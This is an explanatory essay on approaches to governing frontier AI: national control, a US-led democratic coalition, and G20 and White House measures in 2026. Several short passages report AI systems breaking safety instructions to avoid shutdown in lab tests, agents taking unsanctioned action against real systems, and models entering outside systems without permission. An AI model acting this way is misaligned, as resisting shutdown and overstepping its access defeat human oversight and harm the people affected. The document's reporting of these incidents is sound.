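# National and transnational approaches to governing frontier AI, and the prospects for a coalition of democracies

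## What shared rules for frontier AI are, and who would have to agree to them

International governance of frontier AI is the effort by governments to agree on how companies should build, test and release the most capable artificial-intelligence models. Most governments still take a national approach, in which each makes and enforces its own AI rules and accepts no outside authority over them. Under a transnational approach, several states share rules, testing or enforcement through a treaty, common technical standards or a joint institution. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest in this direction, with an AI Act that binds all its member states. Whether anything similar could or should exist on a larger scale is an open question as the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, prepare to meet in Miami in December 2026. Britain takes over the group's presidency after that meeting.

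### Frontier models and harms that cross borders

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators often use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) carries "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall into the EU's stricter tier but outside California's definition.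 Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as frontier models advance.

Many AI harms occur within a single country, and that country's courts can deal with them. For example, a bank might turn down borrowers because of a biased algorithm. The usual examples of harms that no single country's courts can deal with are cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control, though the evidence for them is uneven.

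The case for shared rules is strongest for cyberattacks. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which forty experts wrote in a personal capacity, describes how developers used a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws in widely used software in spring 2026. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. With the help of such models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders used the models in these cases, and the developers limited access to chosen organisations. But attackers can use the same capabilities, and people in every country run the same browsers and operating systems.

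The panel was less sure about biology. It found that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to make and use an engineered biological agent, but added that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The least doubtful part of the risk is that it crosses borders, since a pandemic would spread between countries wherever it began.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. In laboratory tests, according to the panel, systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. There is now some evidence from outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, disclosed nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people, as Schwab and colleagues recount. Two developers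 also published accounts of their own. These incidents fall far short of a system that nobody can shut down, but an agent that can reach real targets in its own country can also reach them in others.

### Why one country's caution helps the others

Much of whether a model can produce harmful output depends on what developers do before they release it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear anywhere people use the model. When one government makes a developer find and fix such a fault, people in every other country benefit without paying for it. Economists call this a positive spillover.

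Because harm from frontier AI can cross borders, each state benefits from other states' precautions and is tempted to leave the cost to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten similar countries could each adopt a precaution that costs 10 in fees, delay and lost business and prevents harm worth 30, spread evenly over all ten. A country that acts alone pays 10 and gets back 3, so it loses 7 even though the world as a whole gains 20. If all ten act, each pays 10, avoids harm worth 30 and gains 20. But any one of them could then gain 27 by dropping out, because it would pay nothing and still benefit from the other nine countries' precautions. This free-rider problem is the basic economic argument for making rules jointly.

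Real countries differ in size, which can ease the problem. A state that would suffer 40 percent of the harm gets back 12 for the 10 it spends, so it has reason to act even if nobody follows. The problem is worse for some dangers, where the care of the least careful developer matters more than everyone's combined effort. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The United Nations panel observed that a firm that has released such a model keeps almost no ability to prevent misuse and cannot withdraw it. Nine careful countries may then get much less for their money than the calculation above suggests.

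Competition adds to the temptation, since a government that slows its own developers may lose business to foreign ones. The panel warned of a "race to the bottom" between companies and countries, and thought that rapid agreement on shared standards could reduce it. This was a judgement about incentives, and the panel gave no count of rules that governments had weakened for fear of a rival. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's delegate gave a similar warning at a UN meeting in Geneva in July.

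### Where the power to regulate lies

A rule on frontier models does little unless it applies to the few firms that train them. According to the United Nations panel's report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91 percent of the total. The panel also estimated that the United States holds 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for all other countries.

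The widely quoted figures of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China are usually presented as new, but they match what the research group Epoch AI reported for May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Later estimates, which use other methods, are still lower for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate, as of October 2026, that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead of location and puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may have supplied roughly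 a third of China's total through 2025, according to Epoch's median estimate.

The American lead is very large on every measure, though the exact Chinese share depends on what one counts. Influence over AI does not depend only on these percentages. Chinese institutions made about a third of the notable models of 2025 with far less than a third of the world's computing power.

In the United States, the hardware belongs to very few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The rest of the world is not about to catch up. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, while companies and governments worldwide put almost $1 trillion into data centres.

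The supply of chips is even more concentrated. In several steps of the supply chain, one company has 80 percent or more of the world market, the United Nations panel noted. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A government with such a company on its territory can use export controls, which are national rules that forbid or license the transfer of goods, technology or access to foreigners. The Dutch government therefore has leverage over frontier AI even though no Dutch firm trains a frontier model.

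In practice, a government has leverage over a developer if the company has its headquarters or data centres in that country, gets its chips from there, or sells there. The United States has some leverage in all four ways. China has strong leverage over Chinese companies but little over American ones. Most other governments can only set conditions on sale and use in their own markets.

Writers on AI call the more influential of these other governments middle powers. A middle power is a state, or the EU, that hosts no frontier developer but has weight as a market, regulator or diplomatic actor. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. France and Canada are borderline cases because they host Mistral AI and Cohere, which train general-purpose models, though with less computation than California's threshold,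 according to outside estimates. The United Kingdom is also borderline because Google DeepMind has its head office in London, although its parent company is in California. Schwab and colleagues say that middle powers must all govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. This slightly understates the power of the EU, which can fine foreign developers that sell there.

A middle power can have any form of government. An open democratic society is a state with competitive elections, independent courts, civil liberties and a free press. Japan is both a middle power and an open democratic society, while the United Arab Emirates is a middle power but not a democracy. Of the two countries that middle powers must reckon with, the United States is a democracy and China is not. Many countries fall somewhere in between, and whether they count as democracies is disputed.

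### Binding or voluntary, universal or small

A court or regulator can act against someone who breaks binding law. Soft law consists of declarations, codes and pledges without legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding, while the code of conduct for developers that came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, is soft law. Soft law is far more common. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in their twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* similarly concludes that the international AI summits support discussion but do not lead to binding agreements.

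Who joins an agreement is a separate question from whether it is legally binding. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a standard definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles of appropriate conduct for a whole class of actions. It contrasts this inclusive and routine form of dialogue with "minilateralism", in which a handful of states deal with each other, and with coalitions of the willing. A small group may also be a club, whose members follow common rules in return for benefits that the club can withhold from outsiders. Small groups find it easier to agree, but they leave many people out. According to UN trade and development figures cited by the scientific panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

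Companies attend many of these meetings. Tanner and colleagues describe how France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. But Natorski finds that states still have the deciding role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out commitments. An agreement on frontier AI therefore needs governments' consent, and the most important governments for enforcement are those with developers, data centres or chipmakers in their territory.

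The main forums share many members. The figures for Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization come from Tanner and colleagues, writing in August 2026.

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | Non-binding recommendation | AI principles (2019); tracking of national policies and AI incidents |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Non-binding | Leaders' declarations; the Hiroshima AI Process for the most advanced systems |
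| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union; includes the US and China | Non-binding | Economic coordination among large economies; AI principles (2019) |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; 11 others helped negotiate its AI treaty | Binding on states that ratify the treaty | 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| AI summits | A wide and changing list of states, with companies | Non-binding declarations | Periodic high-level talks on AI safety and opportunity, since 2023 |
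| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | AI institutes and offices of a small group of governments, without China | None | Common methods for testing advanced models |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | None | Open discussion: Geneva in July 2026, New York in May 2027 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | None; makes no policy recommendations | Regular assessment of the evidence on non-military AI |
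| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, under US leadership | Non-binding declaration | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states have signed, on China's initiative | Agreement to found an organisation | Cooperation on AI innovation, with a planned seat in Shanghai |

No forum on this list has both universal membership and binding rules for frontier developers.

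### The four positions

Supporters of the national approach think each state should write and enforce its own rules in the way it usually regulates, such as through detailed laws in advance or liability after harm, and should answer to no outside authority. Advocates of a democratic coalition want the United States and other open democratic societies to agree on common rules and reserve certain benefits, such as access to advanced chips, for states that follow them. Others want the middle powers to build shared rules and testing with any willing states, without waiting for the United States. Universalists argue that the rules have to include every state, China among them, because dangerous models can come from any country and do damage in any other.

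## The case for leaving AI rules to each nation

The United States now defends the national approach more forcefully than any other government. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest official version of the argument at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

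### Voters, mistakes, experiments and rivals

Voters can remove a government whose AI rules they dislike, but not the staff of an international agency or the foreign officials on its board. Kratsios said that international efforts were either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination, but many arrangements fall between the two. For example, a parliament can ratify a treaty with narrow duties and withdraw from it later.

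Early rules may also be wrong. A legislature can fix its own bad statute, but the members of a treaty usually have to agree on any amendment, and some of them will want to keep the rule. AI is also changing so fast that a treaty on it might be out of date before it came into force. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force.

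Kratsios cited nuclear power as a cautionary example, describing it as a foundation for abundance that the world abandoned. The example supports the case against heavy regulation better than the case for national regulation, because national authorities license reactors and most countries that gave up nuclear power chose to do so themselves.

Separate rules also let governments learn from each other. The EU has a binding AI Act, while the United States relies on voluntary pledges. If Europeans wait longer for new models, or if lightly regulated companies have more accidents, other governments can see this and adjust. With a single worldwide rule, they would have no alternative to compare it with. This argument is strongest for mistakes that a country can survive and undo. The effects of different rules are also hard to separate for frontier models, because developers sell much the same model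 everywhere, and Americans benefit from any extra testing that European law requires.

The argument from rivalry gives only the leading country a reason to keep AI rules national. In May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on AI security. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". That order was a purely American measure, and an international one would raise the further worry that rivals would help write it and then might not follow it. Kratsios offered countries without a lead a different reason in New Delhi, where he said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

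### From the Paris summit to New Delhi

At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). Stancy (2025) reported in *'Deregulatory flavor'* that Vance also cautioned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI. More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but Associated Press (2025) noted that the United States did not.

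Supporters saw Vance's speech as a change of principle. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises it for rejecting precautionary regulation, in which officials restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe. The institute prefers "permissionless innovation", in which companies may release a product without first seeking approval.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned the speech into policy. Kratsios later described the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that Trump issued three executive orders alongside the plan, including one that created a programme to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI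 Governance Reveals*, this export order aims to have American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide.

That aim is in tension with the claim that governance must be local. Kratsios said in New Delhi that Washington did not want to impose global standards, and that buyers would own and control what American companies built for them. A government may choose American technology freely, but once its hospitals and ministries run on American models, it depends on decisions that American companies and officials make about those models.

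Kratsios also told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Yet the United States endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, as did China, the EU and every other G7 country, according to Brookings. The US government seems to object to outside authority and to an emphasis on risk, since it will sign a non-binding text it likes.

### What the G20 ministers agreed

Washington took this position to the G20 when it held the presidency in 2026. Before technology and commerce ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report. Kratsios asked the ministers to keep new regulation for "novel considerations". Canada planned to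 argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, called the request procedural because Washington was asking others not to create bodies that could write rules, and was not proposing rules of its own.

G20 ministers adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, a short non-binding text that covers a technology from research through trials to general use. They aim to fund basic research and to offer "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes selected rules. Once a technology is in use, they want governments to apply each sector's existing rules and add new ones only to fill gaps. A bank supervisor would therefore deal with AI in lending, and a medical regulator with AI in diagnosis. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that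 Kratsios gave drone delivery as an example of a gap, since existing aviation rules did not anticipate it.

In one sentence, the ministers call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The first half states the American position. The second lets members keep attending UN dialogues and AI summits, though "discussions" is a weaker word than "negotiations" or "commitments". Elsewhere, the ministers support voluntary cooperation and international technical standards. The EU could accept all this without changing its approach, since its own policies already bind 27 states.

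Washington had asked for a promise not to create new AI bodies, at home or internationally, but the principles do not contain one. Their limit on new regulation is also loose, because a government can always say that frontier models raise novel considerations, much as Kratsios said of drones.

The principles never mention artificial intelligence by name. They contain nothing on frontier models, testing dangerous models before release, reporting incidents or harm that crosses borders. In a longer statement from the same meeting, the G20 (2026) discusses AI at length, mainly its use in public services, its effects on work and its treatment under copyright law. The ministers affirm in that statement that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. They want international collaboration on weaknesses in industrial supply chains but ask for nothing similar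 on dangerous capabilities in AI models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed. South Africa, a founding member, was not one of them because the United States had declined to invite it to any G20 meeting during the US presidency of the group, according to IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026). Lutnick's number matches the G20's 21 members minus South Africa, which would mean China agreed. But neither text lists the delegations, and China's embassy in Washington did not answer when Reuters asked about attendance.

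G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, again without South Africa and with Poland added, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The G20 cannot enforce its agreements, but Stan argues that their wording still matters because governments cite it when they act at home.

### National control in American practice

The American version of national control has little binding law. Its main government procedure comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals.

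*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. These partners might be operators of power grids or hospitals, so the 30 days can fall well before any public launch. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit.

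A developer can therefore decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies this as a possible gap in coverage and adds that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money and did not define a covered model. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was good at helping someone make a pathogen but poor at hacking. The government does have harsher tools, and that same month it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

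Officials reviewed the resulting framework with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August and then kept it private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported. Smaller AI companies were also unhappy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The secrecy undercuts two of the main arguments for national control, because voters cannot judge the framework and other governments cannot learn from it. There may be good security reasons to hide the test questions, but they do not obviously justify hiding the whole procedure.

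On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a broader document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here is simply the president's preferred name for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

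- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into other systems.
- **Internal checks.** A separate team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- **External audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
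- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These duties cover more dangers than the executive order does, and they continue after a model's release. But they have no legal force. Trump called them "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement. The reports go to a company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell the government or the public what the auditors found. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although they are among the five companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power.

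In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the joint commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Duball reported that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in how developers race each other would reduce the risks. The companies' recent record gives his view some support. By the time they signed, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own. But these disclosures are also why the document has a clause about hacking. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments "a start", and the text allows that governments might eventually turn them into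 law.

Trump currently opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so apart from some state laws, there are few binding AI rules for which American voters can hold anyone accountable. They can still vote against politicians for choosing self-regulation over legislation.

### Sovereignty in Beijing and New Delhi

Other large states also defend sovereignty over AI rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on countries to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI products abroad, and opposed the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It fears foreign political influence, a concern that has little to do with Washington's wish to spare companies from regulation. China also doesn't object to global bodies in principle. It is founding one, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and IANS reported that in October 2026 China's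 foreign ministry praised the G20's role in "improving global governance". Beijing believes every state should take part in the international discussion and none should dictate China's domestic rules.

India's reasons have more to do with development and independence. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for now. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, said India rejected the idea that AI is a race between the United States and China more confidently than any other country, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. A country that wants to buy foreign models, build its own and stay out of the rivalry has good reason to avoid rules written by either power. These governments can all endorse a statement about sovereignty and still disagree about how a state should use it.

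### Harm from abroad and pressure to lower standards

The argument from voters weakens when harm crosses a border. If criminals use an American model to attack hospitals in Brazil, Brazilians cannot vote out the American officials who left the model's testing to its developer. They can ask their own government to restrict the model's sale, but that does little against attackers in other countries.

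One reply is that the leading state will protect others while protecting itself. A country that suffers a large enough share of the damage has reason to act alone. The United States, for example, issued Executive Order 14409 out of concern for American systems, and the order created a clearing house to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. People abroad who use the same software benefit from those repairs. This works well for cyberattacks, to which the United States is highly exposed, but it does less for people who face harms that Americans hardly notice, such as fraud in a language few Americans speak.

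Defenders can also point to criminal law. Under the order, the attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution comes after the damage, though, and American police often cannot arrest an offender in another country.

Voluntary cooperation is the most promising of the replies. Stan reported that, in the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The board brings together national financial authorities, and its standards have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them. The board is evidence that states can share warnings and agree on standards without giving up the power to make law. Someone who cares mainly about sovereignty could accept a similar body for frontier AI. Washington's request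 to the G20 went further than sovereignty requires, because it would have ruled out even an advisory body if that body oversaw AI development.

The executive order's history also bears on the fear that competition drives standards down. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Technology companies pushed for a shorter period, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), and the final order cut it to 30. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, found no other substantive difference between the draft Trump refused to sign and the order he signed less than two weeks later. Trump had cited America's lead over China as his reason for refusing, so this comes close to a documented case of rivalry weakening even a voluntary safeguard.

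This is still a single case, and the 90-day period never took effect. Lobbying or a general dislike of regulation might have produced the same cut even if China had no AI industry. American policy has also tightened at times. Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 he had a framework for reviewing models before release and six signatures on a promise of outside audits. Defenders of the national approach can fairly say that governments tighten their rules when they see danger. Kratsios added a commercial reason in New Delhi, saying that people will not adopt AI unless public policy gives them grounds to trust it.

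Both replies depend on learning from problems after they appear. That may be good enough for software flaws, which engineers can repair, but a government that waited for the first engineered pandemic would act too late. The argument from rivalry is also incomplete. If the concern is that China would catch up during a longer review, an agreement that slowed both countries equally would address it, provided each could check whether the other was complying.

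## The case for a coalition of democracies led by the United States

Supporters of a democratic coalition do not expect China to help write shared rules for frontier AI or to follow them. They want democracies to agree on the rules first, then use their control of chips and models to bring in more states. Foreign-policy writers developed much of this plan in 2020, when governments were worried about Chinese mobile networks.

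### From mobile networks to frontier AI

In mid-2020 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, was considering a "D-10" of leading democracies, made up of the G7 countries plus South Korea, India and Australia. Brattberg and Judah (2020), in *Forget the G-7, Build the D-10*, wanted the group to do only two things, which were to develop alternatives to 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and to make its members less dependent on China for critical supplies. They denied that this was an anti-China alliance. They kept the agenda short because even the first Trump administration might cooperate on these two problems. They also thought the group would make it harder for the United States to act alone.

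That October Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine made a broader case in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). They judged that China had overtaken the United States in several technologies, including 5G, facial recognition and digital payments. They thought the United States still led in AI and chip production but had fallen behind China in planning how to use them. Fontaine ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which called the proposed group a "T-12" (CNAS, 2020).

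CNAS also published a blueprint, *Common Code* (2020), which names eleven founding members, including the Netherlands, home of ASML, and leaves India for a later expansion. Members would need large economies, broad technical ability and a commitment to liberal democracy and human rights. They would sign no treaty and decide by consensus. Their early tasks would include aligning export controls on chipmaking equipment and agreeing on how governments may use surveillance technology.

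Soon after the US election of November 2020, Steven Feldstein raised doubts that still apply in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* He argued that a group meant to hold back Chinese technology would focus on intelligence and export controls, that one meant to spread democratic norms would focus on diplomacy, and that officials had too little time to do both well. A small club would also leave out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, whose choices would help determine how far Chinese technology spread in their regions. He added that Europe and the United States disagreed about regulation, and that Washington had no settled technology policy of its own. Advocates have since proposed admitting the swing states gradually, but the transatlantic gap on regulation has widened since the EU adopted its AI Act.

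### Amodei's "entente"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made AI central to the case for a coalition of democracies. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which the coalition would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

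The resulting lead might be only temporary, and the coalition would use it to build up military superiority and to offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and accepting the benefits. He called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

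Amodei said in a footnote that RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, was about to publish a paper with roughly the same strategy. Two months later, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and three other well-connected writers made a similar appeal in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). They urged the United States to start working with its allies at once to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Amodei later thanked Matheny, Cuéllar and Fontaine for comments on drafts of his next proposal, so these plans come partly from one circle of people.

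### What the 2026 plan assumes

Amodei published the next proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. Its argument for a coalition starts from a claim about military power. If current trends hold for another year or two, Amodei expects developers to reach what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government with 100 million such artificial workers could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research, and other tasks. An army without such AI, or with AI three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

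Amodei also fears that AI could make autocracy permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A fully automated drone army might carry out any order, and an AI system could infer the private details of every citizen's life from data already widely available. If such a regime could never fall, other countries could not wait it out. He thinks democracies could also become autocracies, and he wants new legal limits on their governments.

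The military premise supports the case more strongly, because even a government that doubts AI can make dictatorship permanent has reason to avoid falling behind a rival's army. But the comparison with swordsmen assumes a three-year gap, and Amodei's own account of China suggests that the gap was smaller. In a 2025 interview, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American developers. The coalition could not count on starting with a three-year lead and would probably have to create one.

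Other security analysts reject the idea that AI competition is a sprint. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* predicts a marathon in which the spread and use of AI matter more than who first builds a particular system. On that view, a short lead in the best models would be much less decisive than Amodei supposes.

### The plan part by part

Coalition members would first secure the supply chain by sharing chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and jointly denying both to adversaries. The United States cannot do this alone, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies control essential steps in production. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* adds that allies can open or close their own markets to AI products and have their own ties with influential third countries. Amodei credits American export controls with much of the US lead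 and wants allies to adopt similar ones, though the evidence on how much the controls hold China back is disputed. Pax Silica, a nonbinding American-led declaration on supply chains, covers some of the same issues.

Members would also coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. For the United States, Amodei wants a system modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for those three dangers and for the ability to automate AI research, which could bring on the other dangers sooner. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over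 $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have 15 days to report a serious security incident.

Common rules of this kind would spare companies from meeting several incompatible standards and let regulators learn from each other's tests. But the United States has no such federal law. Unless Congress acted first, the United States would be asking other members to accept duties that its own companies did not have.

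Members would share benefits beyond chips. They could align their approval of medicines, for example, so that drugs discovered with AI reach patients sooner, and they could help developing countries use AI. Amodei adds cooperation on employment, because job losses in one country can spread to others as financial crises do. Cooperation on employment may be a good idea, but Feldstein's warning about overloaded agendas applies to it because it has little to do with testing models or controlling chips.

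As part of mutual defence, members would protect each other from adversaries' AI and ensure that together they had enough cyberdefences, drones and secure computing power. They would also share intelligence gathered using AI. Amodei does not say whether an attack on one member would oblige the others to respond. NATO members already have such an obligation, and many governments would hesitate to accept a second one.

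The plan would also require members to reject the AI-powered tyranny that Amodei described in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and to adopt safeguards against it at home. His suggested safeguards include putting autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures, banning their use against a country's own people, and stopping governments from buying citizens' personal data in bulk for surveillance. The United States would fail part of this test today because, as Amodei complains, its law permits such purchases, and it would have to change that law if the coalition took the condition seriously.

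Like-minded democracies would found the coalition and then admit countries that were "less naturally aligned" but ready to meet its standards. Every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. In 2024 Amodei asked newcomers to support a strategy for promoting democracy. The 2026 terms are easier for a non-democracy to accept, because it could in principle limit its use of AI against its citizens without holding competitive elections.

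### The lunch at Évian

Amodei took the idea to the G7 leaders at a closed lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. He and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on trade in chips and components that excluded China. Access to models was a significant addition, because the supply-chain terms in his essay covered only chips and chipmaking machines.

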